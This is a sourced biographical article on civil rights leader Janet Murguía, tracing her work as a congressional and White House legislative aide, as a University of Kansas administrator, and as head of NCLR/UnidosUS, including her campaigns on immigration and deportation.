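# Janet Murguía's career, from Kansas and the Clinton White House to UnidosUS

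## From the University of Kansas to Congress, the White House and the Gore campaign

Janet Murguía is an American lawyer and civil rights advocate who has led UnidosUS since 2005. UnidosUS, called the National Council of La Raza (NCLR) until 2017, is the largest Latino civil rights and advocacy organisation in the United States. Founded in 1968 and based in Washington, it works with nearly 300 affiliates, which are independent community organisations. Earlier in her career, Murguía was a political staffer, working for a congressman, then for President Bill Clinton, and then for Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

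### Kansas and Capitol Hill

Murguía grew up in Argentine, a district of Kansas City, Kansas, where her father, an immigrant from Mexico, worked as a labourer for a steel company. Her three degrees are all from the University of Kansas. PBS News' biography *Janet Murguia* lists a bachelor of science in journalism, a bachelor of arts in Spanish and a law degree. The National Assessment Governing Board's biography *Janet Murguía* dates the first two to 1982 and the law degree to 1985.

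Her first known job in Washington was as legislative counsel to Jim Slattery, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Kansas. A legislative counsel in a member's office is a lawyer who follows bills on the member's behalf. That typically means reading drafts for their legal effect, working on amendments, briefing the member before hearings and votes, and meeting the lobbyists and constituents who want a clause changed. (The House also has a separate Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers draft bills for any member who asks. Murguía worked for Slattery, not for that office.)

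She worked for Slattery for seven years, according to *KU vice chancellor to leave university*, a January 2004 Lawrence Journal-World story about her move to NCLR. Her biographies don't name any of the bills or subjects she handled for him.

The dates also leave a gap of about two years between law school, which she finished in 1985, and her start in Washington. Counting back seven years from 1994, when she joined the White House, puts that start in about 1987. So does the same story's figure of 14 years in Washington before her return to Kansas in 2001. The business magazine Hispanic Executive has her going to Capitol Hill "right out of law school", which does not fit unless the newspaper's figures are well off. Rounding could shrink the gap to a year or so. Neither the newspaper nor her longer biographies cover what she did in between.

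Hispanic Executive also reports that she later became counsel for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where she would have answered to the committee's leadership rather than to one member. The claim may be true, but no other source supports it. The Lawrence Journal-World and the National Assessment Governing Board both say she went straight from Slattery's office to the White House, and the magazine is unreliable on at least one other point, her part in the Gore campaign. The post is best left off her record until the committee's staff lists for those years confirm it.

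### How the Office of Legislative Affairs works

At the White House, Murguía worked in the Office of Legislative Affairs, whose staff present the president's positions to Congress and report back on votes and objections. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions*, a guide to senior government jobs, describes the office as the president's primary liaison to Congress.

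Senior White House aides rank, from the top, as assistant to the president, deputy assistant or special assistant. The Government Publishing Office's (GPO) *Congressional Directory* of June 1997 lists John Hilley as the office's director and Susan Brophy as deputy director. Below them, each chamber had a team of three special assistants under a deputy assistant. Murguía headed the House team, while the top Senate post was vacant that month. GPO's *United States Government Manual* (1997), dated a little earlier, lists four special assistants for the House, so the team covered 435 members with four or five people, including Murguía. The arrangement outlasted Clinton. A White House (2001) press release from George W. Bush's second week in office named one deputy for the House and another for the Senate.

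The House and Senate have their own leaders, rules and calendars, and a concession that wins votes in one can lose votes in the other. Patrick Griffin, who directed the office when Murguía arrived, gave an example in the Miller Center's *Dr. Patrick J. Griffin Oral History*, an interview for the University of Virginia's archive on the presidency. In 1993 the administration pressed House members to back an energy tax, known as the BTU tax after the British thermal unit, and then gave way in the Senate. House members felt they had taken a dangerous vote for nothing. When Griffin took over at the start of 1994, they were saying that Clinton would "BTU" them again, and anyone whose job was to ask them for votes had to deal with that resentment.

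Griffin said the chief of staff met a small group of senior aides each morning and handed out assignments, which the legislative staff then went to the Capitol to carry out. Griffin came back at night to 70 or 80 telephone messages and half a dozen aides waiting outside the office to ask whether they could promise something to a member. They waited because Griffin's predecessor, Howard Paster, had forbidden them to give Congress any answer without approval. Griffin replaced this with an evening meeting over pretzels and beer, and drew up a presentation for the Cabinet that separated the president's own priorities from those of the departments. The system took a few months to settle.

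Griffin recalled that the team would take a morning decision to Congress and learn within hours that a colleague had talked the president out of it. By then Griffin had already spoken to 20 people there. After this had happened a couple of times, Griffin began to wait before acting. Bryce Harlow, whose father had done the same job for an earlier president, warned Griffin that aides who deal with Congress or the press always face the question of whose side they are on. A colleague who disliked their advice could dismiss it as a favour to friends in the Capitol.

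### Her rise in the office, 1994 to 2000

Paster had chosen Murguía but left before completing the hiring, so the decision fell to Griffin. Griffin told the Miller Center that he was hesitant at first but "really glad" after working with her for a while, and that she "wound up doing quite well". His praise carries some weight because he was generally critical of the staff. He thought they knew the substance of the bills and what was happening in every committee, but that some of them could not deal directly with members of Congress or handle important meetings. He did not name them.

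Government directories give rough dates for her titles. GPO's *United States Government Manual* (1995) lists her, as of July of that year, as a special assistant to the president for legislative affairs, the lowest of the three ranks. Lorraine Miller then held the senior House post. Murguía had taken it over by the following year. GPO's *The Plum Book (United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions)* (1996), a list of federal posts and the people in them, lists her as deputy assistant to the president for legislative affairs, with responsibility for the House. Both 1997 directories give the same title.

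She was next promoted between the summers of 1997 and 1999. GPO's *Congressional Directory for the 106th Congress* (1999), from June 1999, lists her as deputy assistant to the president and deputy director for legislative affairs, directly under a new director, Lawrence Stein. By then, Chuck Brain ran the House team and Tracey Thornton the Senate team. Murguía kept the same rank but had moved from running one team to being second in charge of an office that dealt with both chambers.

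These dates are outer limits, because directories lag behind appointments. The *Congressional Directory* of June 1997, for example, still lists Marcia Hale as head of relations with state and local governments, although the *Government Manual* of 30 May already listed Mickey Ibarra in her place. An error of a few months would not change the order of Murguía's jobs.

Some later accounts blur that order. Murguía was still a special assistant in July 1995, but InfluenceWatch, a website with a critical profile of her, lists her as a deputy assistant to the president before she became deputy director, which implies that she held the higher rank for all six years. The National Assessment Governing Board's biography is more precise, saying that she worked at the White House from 1994 to 2000, "ultimately" as deputy assistant. The National Urban League's *Janet Murguía* has almost the same sentence,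 so the two biographies probably come from one text and should not count as independent confirmation. Hispanic Executive gives the correct order, though it is imprecise elsewhere.

According to the National Assessment Governing Board, as deputy director she managed the legislative staff, acted as a senior liaison to Congress, and gave the president strategic and legislative advice. The 1999 directory confirms her position in the hierarchy, but no colleague's account covers how often she advised Clinton in person, or on what. Hispanic Executive reported that the promotion brought her a desk in the West Wing. Griffin, who recalled refusing to give up the director's room to Harold Ickes, then an incoming senior aide, came to think that the location of one's office was "a very important thing".

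### Bills and votes

There is little record of what she worked on. Her biographies give her exact titles but mention no bill she helped pass or vote she helped win.

In 1994, Murguía's first year in the White House, Clinton was trying to pass a health care bill that, by Griffin's account, ran to 700 pages and needed approval from 27 committees. One of the places it stalled was the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, John Dingell, did not reach a deal with Jim Cooper, a more junior Democrat. No source places Murguía in those talks, though she would have been an obvious person to send if she really had been counsel to that committee. Griffin told the Miller Center that Ickes was in charge of the health care effort, Hillary Clinton was closely involved, and Griffin himself handled the bill in Congress.

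The same caution applies to her time at the head of the House team. Republicans had won control of Congress in the November 1994 elections, before she took the post, so she had to seek votes in a chamber the other party ran. Griffin had begun to adapt by March 1995, when he and his Senate deputy, Steve Ricchetti, attended a weekly meeting of the staff directors of the Senate's Republican-led committees. Murguía presumably had to build similar contacts in the House, but there is no comparable account of how she did it. The best evidence of her performance is that she was promoted twice in about five years, under directors who had not hired her, which suggests they found her useful. The promotions do not show that she was responsible for any of Clinton's legislative successes or failures.

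### The Gore campaign

Murguía left the White House for Gore's presidential campaign. She was still deputy director in June 1999, and InfluenceWatch dates her move to 2000. The *Executive Branch* chapter of the 2000 Plum Book is consistent with that date, as it no longer lists her and names Kay Casstevens as deputy director.

Murguía was deputy campaign manager and director of constituency outreach, the part of a campaign that deals with organised groups of voters, such as trade unions or ethnic and religious associations. She was the main link between Gore and the national groups, and she also spoke for the campaign in the press and on radio and television. Her work with the groups resembled her work in Congress, because she took a politician's positions to people who answered to members of their own and reported back what they wanted in return. For six years she had dealt mainly with legislators,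 but now she dealt with organisations of the kind she would later lead.

Donna Brazile, not Murguía, managed the campaign, although Hispanic Executive wrote that Gore asked Murguía to lead it. Brazile reported to Tony Coelho, the campaign's chairman. When Brazile was appointed in October 1999, Salon (1999) quoted a friend who said that she had probably asked to report directly to Gore; Gore turned her down. On paper, a deputy manager was therefore at least two levels below the top of the organisation.

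A commentary in the Lawrence Journal-World (2004) recalled Murguía as one of the advisers closest to Gore. It appeared in the university's home town just as she was leaving for a national post, and it gives no example of her advice. Her two titles are well established, but the evidence for her closeness to Gore is this one admiring remark.

Gore lost the election in December 2000, when the Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount. No measure exists of how many votes the outreach operation won, or of Murguía's share in them. In July 2001 she returned to the University of Kansas, this time as a senior administrator.

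## Running university relations at Kansas, and the move to La Raza, 2001 to 2004

### A new post

Robert Hemenway, chancellor of the University of Kansas (KU), created the post of executive vice chancellor for university relations in 2001 and appointed Murguía as its first holder. She started on 1 July. The post put one administrator in charge of the university's lobbying, public relations, trademark licensing and visitor centre, as well as Kansas Public Radio and the Audio-Reader Network, which reads printed matter aloud for blind listeners. *Jayhawk alumna leads administration* (Nelson, 2002) reports that Murguía had interned at the radio station as a student.

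The job ranked equally with those of the provost of the main campus in Lawrence and the head of the medical centre. Kansas Alumni's *To serve and promote* (2001) reported that a task force had first suggested this arrangement in 1996. Hemenway wanted Murguía to improve how the university explained itself to the public, which critics thought it did badly, and to repair its poor relations with the state legislature.

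Murguía was a Democrat who had just helped run Al Gore's campaign, and she would have to persuade a Republican-controlled legislature. The Republican governor, Bill Graves, and both of the state's Republican US senators, Pat Roberts and Sam Brownback, praised her appointment, but none of them had a vote in the legislature.

### The budget session of 2002

Hemenway had hired Murguía mainly to improve the university's image, but state budget cuts took up much of her first year. Marlin Rein, who had directed the university's governmental relations and budget since 1995, retired in December 2001, just before the legislature met. Murguía left the position empty for the session and divided the work, as Cassell (2002) described in *Lobbying a KU priority in light of budget crunch*. Jon Josserand, an assistant for governmental relations, followed the daily hearings in Topeka, while Murguía met legislators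 one at a time and worked on the budget with the university's director of administration.

Graves had proposed cutting higher education by $27 million, or 3.8 per cent. Two Republican state senators proposed a smaller cut of $8.5 million, or 1.2 per cent. The legislature also looked unlikely to provide almost $25 million more that it had promised in 1999 for salaries and performance grants. Hemenway told the Lawrence campus and the medical centre to prepare for cuts of 5 per cent. Murguía said that she would rather have come a few years earlier, when the argument was about how to use new money.

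Murguía told Cassell (2002), in *Vice chancellor ends challenging first year*, that lobbying in Topeka was like "almost dealing with three parties" because the Republicans were so sharply split between moderates and conservatives. In *Statewide Advocacy*, an essay she wrote after the session, she explained that moderate Republicans usually allied with the Democrats, but that year the Democrats sided with the conservative Republicans. She attributed this to political manoeuvring rather than shared ideas. The partisanship also surprised her. She wrote that she heard "mean-spirited" comments about the governor's address in the first week, and that partisanship had not started so early in a session in Washington.

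Her main response was to lobby together with the other five state universities. All six answer to the Kansas Board of Regents and draw on the same pool of state money, so each has a reason to lobby against the rest. Dick Carter, who handled external relations for the regents, argued that no university gains from that competition and that they should push together for a larger pool. Murguía had heard on arriving that KU worked badly with the others. She took KU's case through the regents and got the universities to use the same message, which she said required "a lot of discipline and trust building". She also made allies among the leaders of the state's schools.

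The public part of the campaign included a bus trip for legislators to Kansas State University, where they heard about plans for research buildings. University leaders and the six mascots visited an elementary school in Silver Lake, which drew press coverage. In Wichita, business leaders joined the Kansas Chamber of Commerce and Industry in calling for higher taxes to pay for education. The Wichita event was probably the most useful with Republicans, who could more easily dismiss a request for taxes from the universities. Murguía also wanted voters to write to their legislators, and noted with approval that Kansas State had asked its football coach to write.

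Murguía deserves only part of the credit for the universities' joint lobbying. The regents already wanted the universities to lobby together, and their president, Kim Wilcox, told Cassell that the budget was the motivation. But Carter called Murguía an important part of the effort.

The legislature cut less than some of the session's proposals would have, and Murguía credited the universities' cooperation. But by October 2002 she was telling the university's Senate Executive Committee, which represents faculty, staff and students, that the aim for the next session might be to "minimize losses". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Murguia asks SenEx to rally for higher ed funding* reported that she urged its members to contact their legislators and to send groups to Topeka. The committee's chairman, Larry Draper, replied that some people told the faculty to write to legislators and others told them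 to keep out of it.

In February 2003 Hemenway told a state House committee that the university had lost $18.8 million, or 8 per cent of its budget, that fiscal year, according to the University Daily Kansan's *News briefs* (2003). This total includes costs the state had left unfunded as well as direct cuts, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages proposed a year earlier. It was still a bad result, but falling state revenue was the main cause, and there is no way to tell how much more the university would have lost with a different lobbyist or none.

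### Scattered communicators

The image work went more slowly. Many of the university's schools and departments had their own communications staff, who often did not consult one another. Murguía called them the "KU communicators" and planned to centralise them. She wanted them to agree on common themes, share information with the alumni and endowment associations, and save money by buying advertising together. Her division would also begin organising events such as homecoming and the university's presence at the state fair.

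She had a small staff for this work. Cassell listed an associate, Kevin Boatright, whom Murguía had hired from the University of Wisconsin system at $82,000 a year, plus a secretary and an administrative assistant. Murguía thought the work might need more staff but said hiring would depend on the budget. In the meantime she did much of the publicity in person, giving dozens of speeches in her first year to Rotary clubs and other groups, and touring central and western Kansas with the athletics director.

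The plan's main product was a marketing project for all the campuses, which she started in the summer of 2003, two years after she arrived. Senter (2004) explained in *New ideas help University's reputation* that four teams examined the university's logos and symbols, reputation, student recruitment and case for state funding. The teams, advised by a Washington consulting firm, spent the academic year on surveys and focus groups. The university expected the results in late summer 2004, months after she had left.

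When Murguía left, she told the student newspaper that the marketing effort was among her biggest accomplishments. Clovis (2004), in *University lobbyist leaves for D.C. post*, adds that she was proud of her help in Topeka and of increased diversity on campus, but gives no figures. She had made it a priority to attract and keep students of colour who were the first in their families to attend university, especially in graduate programmes. One such student told Nelson that one of her talks had made him think more seriously about graduate school.

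### The dispute over her salary

Murguía's pay drew complaints from the beginning. She started at $195,000 a year and was earning $198,472 by 2003–04. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, some students, faculty and staff objected to the creation of the post, partly because the university was raising tuition at record rates. Hemenway replied that the university needed the position to consolidate its outreach, and that some of the money came from jobs he had not filled, including Rein's.

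Other evidence suggests that Hemenway was indeed leaving jobs unfilled. The Lawrence Journal-World's *KU announces community liaison* reported that budget constraints kept him from replacing his chief of staff and that he divided the duties among several people, including Murguía. But he did not say how much of her salary the savings covered, so he answered only part of the complaint.

The University Daily Kansan's *Salaries at the University of Kansas* (2001) allows a comparison for her first year:

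| Post | Salary, 2001–02 |
| --- | --- |
| Athletics director | $255,000 |
| Dean of business | $234,756 |
| Chancellor | $219,420 |
| Murguía | $195,000 |
| Provost | $170,269 |
| Average professor | $65,029 |

She earned about $25,000 more than the provost, who held the same rank and oversaw the main campus's academic work, which probably explains much of the resentment. The newspaper also gave a national average of $203,240 for her title, so by that measure the university was not overpaying her.

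### Who judged her work

Hemenway and Carter praised her most warmly. After a year, Hemenway said the university was doing "a much better job of speaking with one voice", and Carter said Murguía had made a significant impact in a short time. Both knew her work well, but Hemenway had created her post and Carter was her partner in the joint front.

An unsigned column in the local newspaper, the Lawrence Journal-World, was much harsher. *Departing KU official carries inspiring family legacy* (2004) called her talented but concluded that she did not fit the job. It said that legislators, none of whom it named, compared her unfavourably with Sue Peterson, Kansas State's well-regarded lobbyist, and that her past as a Democratic strategist bothered those with strong Republican ties. The columnist allowed that she may have had too many responsibilities, and that jealousy and turf wars inside the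 university may have handicapped her before she reached Topeka. The column also claimed that she earned more than most university officials "except the chancellor", overlooking the athletics director and the dean of business.

About a month later, Clovis (2004) reported in the student newspaper article *Murguia's gone but University continues its lobbying efforts* that some legislators saw no difference in the university's lobbying since her departure. She may have added little, or the people she left behind may have been good at the work. Josserand had been covering the hearings all along, and the university had hired Kathy Damron, a former aide to Roberts, as a consultant. Some faculty members complained to Senter that the university had made no progress under Murguía towards Hemenway's goal of ranking among the country's top 25 public universities. That complaint is weak, because a public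 relations office has little control over the research and teaching that make a university's reputation, and she had only two and a half years.

The column's point about party is more persuasive, because a Republican legislator made it on the record. Mark Buhler, a state senator from Lawrence, said that a Republican would probably have an easier time in the job. Paul Davis, a Democratic representative, thought anyone would struggle because more and more legislators were disinclined to support higher education. Both spoke to the Lawrence Journal-World for *KU slow to hire new vice chancellor*, about four months after Murguía resigned. Hemenway was deliberately leaving the post vacant, with Boatright filling in. He wanted the marketing plan first and, three years after creating the post, was still reviewing whether its functions fitted together in one job description. His uncertainty lends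 some support to the suggestion that he had given Murguía too much to do.

### Recruitment by La Raza

Murguía joined the board of NCLR in 2002, while working at the university. She wrote in the National Council of La Raza's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) that she had served for a year and a half before the organisation offered her a job. Her brother Ramon, a lawyer in Kansas City, had earlier chaired the board.

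NCLR announced the opening for an executive director in the summer of 2003, but Murguía did not apply. She was enjoying life in Kansas, close to most of her family, and had "strong reservations" about leaving. Several supporters telephoned to change her mind, including Bill Richardson, the governor of New Mexico, and Henry Cisneros, Clinton's former secretary of housing. She agreed in the autumn to be considered and decided around the new year. NCLR named her executive director and chief operating officer on 7 January 2004.

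The board voted for her unanimously, according to the National Council of La Raza's *A New Chapter Begins* (2004). She was already a board member, her brother had once chaired the board, and its chairman at the time, José Villarreal, had been national treasurer of the Gore campaign when she was its deputy manager. No account explains how the board handled the candidacy of one of its own members, and none reports an objection. Her record would have made her a strong candidate without these ties, and Ramon Murguía pointed to her Washington contacts in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansan's success will take family's story to national level*.

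Hemenway admitted that the timing was awkward for the university. The legislature was due to meet in less than a week, and the universities were asking for a 6 per cent increase in their base funding. Murguía said she felt she was leaving too soon but could not choose when such an opportunity came. She started at NCLR on 8 March.

### The handover from Raul Yzaguirre

NCLR planned for Murguía to run daily operations under Raul Yzaguirre, its president and chief executive, and then succeed him when he retired, which was expected by the end of 2004. This gave her most of a year to learn from Yzaguirre, who had led the organisation since 1974. When he arrived, NCLR had 13 employees, 17 affiliates and a budget of less than $500,000. By 2004 it had 125 employees, more than 300 affiliates and a budget of $28 million, according to the National Council of La Raza's *Yzaguirre to Step Down as NCLR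 President and CEO* (2004).

Villarreal thought the choice of a woman was significant because many people saw NCLR as one of the most important Latino institutions in the country. Putting a woman in charge, he said, "sends a big statement to a community that traditionally has been male-dominated". NCLR's board had voted in 1973 to have equal numbers of men and women, and some men gave up their seats, but the organisation had never had a woman as its leader. Murguía was also its first leader from the Midwest. The organisation began in Arizona as the Southwest Council of La Raza and at first worked only on the concerns of Mexican Americans in the Southwest.

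She and Yzaguirre had dealt differently with people in power. He often criticised presidents in public, and NCLR sometimes suffered for it. In 1981 it lost all its federal funding, which then made up 80 per cent of its budget, and it blamed the loss largely on its policy positions. In 1996 he resigned in protest as chair of Clinton's advisory commission on Hispanic education, while Murguía was seeking votes for Clinton in the House. She told NCLR's magazine that she had learned in her career "how to work with people to find common ground". Fears (2004) reported in *Rights Groups Reassess Strategies* that George W. Bush had declined to address NCLR's annual conference since his election in 2000, so she inherited a strained relationship with the White House.

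In 2004 she toured the country to ask affiliates how NCLR could work better with them. She made that relationship her first priority and publicity her second. "I don't think our story is being told as effectively as it could be," she said, much as she had said of the university three years before. As in Kansas, she began work on a single communications and marketing strategy, this time with help from corporate advisers led by Jim Padilla, the president of Ford.

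On 7 October the board announced that Yzaguirre would retire on 31 December and that it had unanimously chosen Murguía to succeed him. Education Week's *Raul H. Yzaguirre* (2004) gave his age as 65 and hers as 44. The leader of the NAACP was also stepping down on 31 December, and his board was still searching for a replacement. Murguía became NCLR's president and chief executive on 1 January 2005.

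## Leading the National Council of La Raza and UnidosUS since 2005

### How the organisation works

UnidosUS has a national staff, most visible in Washington, and a network of local affiliates. The staff, 177 people in 2023, research public policy, lobby Congress, raise money and pass some of it on. They work mainly on housing, education, health, jobs and immigration, and recently began working on artificial intelligence. The affiliates work directly with the public. For example, Conexión Américas in Nashville helps about 14,000 people a year with job training, education and emergencies, according to an account of the 2025 conference (UnidosUS, 2025). UnidosUS can offer affiliates grants and representation in Washington, but it can't give them orders.

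UnidosUS (2026), a summary of the next conference, gives the organisation's own estimate that its affiliates serve around 8 million people. Much of that service would probably exist without UnidosUS, because affiliates can raise money elsewhere. Tax records better show what the national body contributes. Grantable's *Unidosus*, a compilation of those records for grant seekers, reports 198 grants worth $19.8 million in the year to September 2025, about 30 per cent of all spending. Half the grants were for roughly $54,000 or less, and nearly nine in ten recipients had also received money the year before.

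Revenue has grown since the late 2010s, but unevenly. These figures come from ProPublica's *Unidosus*, a news organisation's database of tax filings, and, for 2025, from Grantable:

| Year to September | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Difference ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 32.0 | 31.6 | +0.4 |
| 2020 | 69.7 | 44.0 | +25.7 |
| 2021 | 69.5 | 50.5 | +19.0 |
| 2022 | 59.8 | 62.8 | −3.1 |
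| 2023 | 55.0 | 63.0 | −8.1 |
| 2024 | 75.9 | 72.3 | +3.5 |
| 2025 | 53.5 | 64.8 | −11.3 |

The 2025 deficit is less alarming when considered alongside earlier years. UnidosUS built up almost $45 million in surpluses in 2020 and 2021 and has since used less than half of that. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, so they can show deficits in later years as they spend the money.

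UnidosUS received $11.5 million in government grants in the 2024 financial year, or 15 per cent of its revenue, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It received another $13.2 million from related organisations and $41.3 million from foundations, companies and other donors. It spent $15.4 million on housing and financial programmes, $14 million on education and job training, and $10.6 million, about 15 per cent of its budget, on policy and advocacy. Advocacy brings Murguía most of her publicity, and some related work, such as voter registration, may fall under other headings.

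Federal money matters more now that Murguía is opposing the administration that controls it. UnidosUS spent $12.3 million of it in the 2025 financial year, nearly a fifth of its total spending, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 402080* (2026). The auditors reported no problems that year, but ProPublica notes that a year earlier they had found a "material weakness" in the organisation's internal controls, a gap serious enough that errors could go uncorrected.

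UnidosUS had total assets of $140 million in 2024, including buildings and money owed to it. Some summaries suggest that this figure is the endowment, which is smaller. Impala's *Balance Sheet*, another compilation of tax data, classes only 30 per cent of those assets, about $42 million, as investments. Total assets had fallen to $125.8 million by September 2025.

The organisation's spending has more than doubled since Murguía arrived in 2004, though inflation accounts for a large part of the increase. The number of affiliates has not grown. Her pay rose from about $543,000 in 2019 to $774,000 in 2025, faster than the organisation's revenue. UnidosUS reported that independent reviewers had compared her pay with that of similar jobs.

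### Three attempts at immigration reform

For most of her first decade as the group's leader, Murguía's main legislative goal was "comprehensive" immigration reform, a single law that would tighten enforcement and give legal status to many of the roughly 11 million immigrants who lacked it. The Senate passed such a bill in 2006, but the House preferred an enforcement-only bill. A second bill died in the Senate in 2007.

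Murguía also challenged television coverage of immigration. In 2008 she debated CNN host Lou Dobbs, who had called illegal immigration a public health threat. InfluenceWatch reports that she described his commentary as hate speech and demanded that CNN stop giving a platform to him and others with similar views. Dobbs left CNN in November 2009, after several Latino groups had campaigned against him, so his departure can't be credited to her alone.

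The best chance for immigration reform came after Obama's re-election in 2012, when leaders of both parties signalled that they wanted a deal. Murguía met Obama at the White House on 5 February 2013 to discuss immigration and the economy, according to a photograph published with NBC News' *Large Latino Group Fed Up With Obama's Deportation Record*. Richard Trumka, the country's most prominent trade union leader, stood beside her as she spoke to reporters. That June the Senate passed an immigration bill written by the Gang of Eight, a group of four Republicans and four Democrats.

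The House never voted on it. John Boehner, its Republican speaker, said in early 2014 that his members did not trust the Obama administration to enforce the law. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Latino advocacy group leader calls Obama ‘deporter in chief’* also cited divisions among Republicans, some of whom feared that the issue would hurt them in the November elections. Murguía argued that reform was on the agenda only because of Latino voters. She was probably right about the Senate in 2013, but many House Republicans had few Latino voters in their districts.

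### "Deporter-in-chief"

NCLR had been privately urging the White House to reduce deportations while publicly blaming Congress, according to WGBH's *National Council of La Raza Dubs Obama Deporter in Chief* (2014). Murguía gave up that approach on 4 March 2014 at an annual NCLR dinner celebrating bipartisanship, where the Gang of Eight were the guests of honour.

In *NCLR 2014 Capital Awards Speech*, Murguía (2014) quoted Boehner's complaint about enforcement and replied, "Seriously? Failing to enforce our laws?" She called Obama "the deporter-in-chief". She said his administration was about to reach two million deportations, far more than any before it, and that a quarter of the people deported were parents of US-citizen children. Obama maintained that he could not act without Congress. She disagreed, but warned that anything he did alone would be limited and temporary.

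Ten months later, she told Latin Post (*Obama Immigration Executive Action*, 2015) that she had used the phrase to show how wrong Boehner was and to push both parties. The speech partly supports her account, since the phrase comes directly after Boehner's words. But she went on to accuse Obama of tearing families apart, and she told an interviewer at the time that the label was "actually a fact".

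An El Tiempo Latino columnist had used the phrase "deporter in chief" in a headline in October 2013 (*About "Deporters*, 2014), before Murguía did, although the Los Angeles Times' *Obama calls himself the ‘champion in chief’ of immigration reform* said she had invented it. The phrase carried more weight from Murguía because she led the largest Latino advocacy group and had worked with Obama.

The fact-checker Julie Kliegman rated Murguía's claim that Obama had deported more people than any other president "Half True". *Activist Janet Murguía calls Obama 'deporter-in-chief'* (Kliegman, 2014) counted only formal removals, leaving out people who went home without a formal order. On that measure, George W. Bush had deported 2.01 million people in eight years and Obama 1.58 million in his first four. Obama's yearly average was 57 per cent higher, but the data stopped in September 2012.

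Later figures indicate that Obama had probably passed Bush's deportation total by the time Murguía spoke, though not by enough to justify "far outstrips" except as a comparison of yearly rates. The Pew Research Center (2016) reported 333,341 deportations in the 2015 financial year, about 81,000 fewer than in 2014, and a second consecutive year of decline. There were therefore about 414,000 in 2014 and more in 2013. Adding 2013 and the five months before her speech brings Obama's total to around 2.2 million.

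Obama answered two days after the speech, at a televised meeting to promote health insurance. "I am the Champion-in-Chief of comprehensive immigration reform," he said, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Jose Diaz-Balert and Enrique Acevedo of Univision News* (2014). He said he had told officials to focus on criminals and gang members and to spare young people who had grown up in the country, but that he could not ignore the rest of the law. Republicans made the opposite criticism from Murguía's, saying he was already too lax.

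A week later, on 13 March, Obama softened his position, telling three Hispanic members of Congress that he had asked the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, to look for more humane ways to enforce the law. Shear (2014) reported in *Obama, Citing a Concern for Families, Orders a Review of Deportations* that one of the three, Luis Gutiérrez, said the community's pleas had got through to the president. Gutiérrez had repeated Murguía's phrase on the House floor. Other groups had been demanding relief for longer than she had, but the timing suggests that her speech added to the pressure.

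On 20 November Obama announced that he would shield millions of immigrants from deportation, mainly parents of citizens and permanent residents. Murguía met him that afternoon and knew much of what he would say, so she had kept her access despite the insult. The Univision presenter Jorge Ramos pointed out that Obama had once said he lacked the power to suspend deportations by executive order. According to CBN's *Univision Anchor Grills Obama on Immigration Order*, Obama replied that the earlier question had been about stopping deportations altogether. House Republicans voted to block the order in January 2015, and the next month a federal judge suspended the protection for parents, which never took effect.

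New instructions about whom to deport took effect, and deportations fell in 2015 to their lowest level since 2007. Murguía's campaign does not explain the whole decline, however, because deportations from inside the country, as opposed to the border, had started falling well before her speech. Econofact, a website that explains economic data, reports that these fell from over 200,000 a year in 2008–2011 to under 70,000 by the end of Obama's presidency. Chishti, Pierce and Bolter (2017), in *The Obama Record on Deportations*, judged his record more nuanced than either set of critics acknowledged.

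### From La Raza to UnidosUS

*Raza* literally means "race", though NCLR had long translated *la raza* as "the people" or "the Hispanic people of the New World". The name came out of the Mexican American movement of the 1960s, whose members used it with pride. Opponents took the literal meaning as evidence of racial separatism. In 2009 Tom Tancredo, a former Republican congressman, compared NCLR to the Ku Klux Klan. The comparison was absurd, since NCLR ran housing counselling and job training, but the name made such attacks easy and NCLR had to keep explaining itself.

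Murguía announced the name change on 10 July 2017. A tax filing on Siviq, another charity-records site, dates the legal change to 3 June. She wanted a name that would unite Latinos of different origins and appeal to younger people. Her argument was reasonable because the organisation had started with Mexican Americans in the Southwest, and many Cuban, Puerto Rican or Dominican families had no tie to the old phrase. Some longtime supporters objected that NCLR was discarding its history and rewarding people who had misrepresented it.

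Under Murguía, UnidosUS has kept parts of the old name. It still gave a Graciela Olivarez La Raza Award in 2026, and its related lender is still called the Raza Development Fund. Critics also still use the name, and InfluenceWatch introduces UnidosUS as the former "La Raza". Revenue rose from $32 million to $42.1 million in the year after the change, but that was also the first full financial year of Donald Trump's presidency, when many civil rights groups attracted new donors. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to the new name and how much to the political climate.

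### Opposing deportations under Trump

Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising mass deportations. Murguía made them the main subject of that August's conference in Kansas City, Missouri, which drew about 1,500 people and marked her twentieth year in charge. "We are under siege," she told the audience. She accused the government of racially profiling citizens and non-citizens, and of arresting people on their way to work, at clinics, at churches and at court. She said fewer than 10 per cent of people in detention had convictions for violent offences.

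The speech had a recent local example. Days earlier, immigration agents had raided two restaurants just across the state line, in Lenexa and Kansas City, Kansas, during lunch. Local activists said the agents detained workers without warning. In Axios' *Latino leaders plan to discuss rising ICE raids during gathering in KC*, a Homeland Security spokeswoman replied that the agents were carrying out a criminal search warrant to rescue victims of human trafficking. The accounts could both be true, since agents could have had a valid warrant and still detained workers it did not cover.

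The administration has defended the wider campaign on similar grounds. Its spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said in March 2026 that it was securing the border and "deporting illegal alien criminals", a statement Hastings (2026) quotes in a critical column. Some Republicans with many Latino constituents support that aim. María Elvira Salazar, a congresswoman from Florida, told reporters that the government "must kick out every criminal here illegally".

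Murguía's 10 per cent figure does not quite refute this, because she counted only convictions for violence, while the administration speaks of criminals in general, who can include people convicted of theft or drunk driving. Comparing the two claims would require the share of detainees with any conviction. Her statement about courts has better support. Immigration lawyers told ABC News, in a report carried by Good Morning America, that officers had been waiting in court buildings to arrest people whose cases had just been dismissed.

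She urged her audience to challenge the government in court, write to Congress and vote, and people at the conference learned about their rights and how to record arrests safely. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles, where the plaintiffs had accused agents of relying on appearance, language and type of work. The chairman of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus condemned the decision as allowing "overt racial profiling".

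By the following spring, the White House showed signs of political discomfort. Worcester (2026), in *White House Says Deportation Policy Remains the Same*, recounts a report that James Blair, a senior aide, had told House Republicans to talk more about removing violent criminals and less about mass deportation. The White House said the policy had not changed. Blair's advice suggests that the policy's opponents were winning part of the public argument, but Murguía was one of many people making their case.

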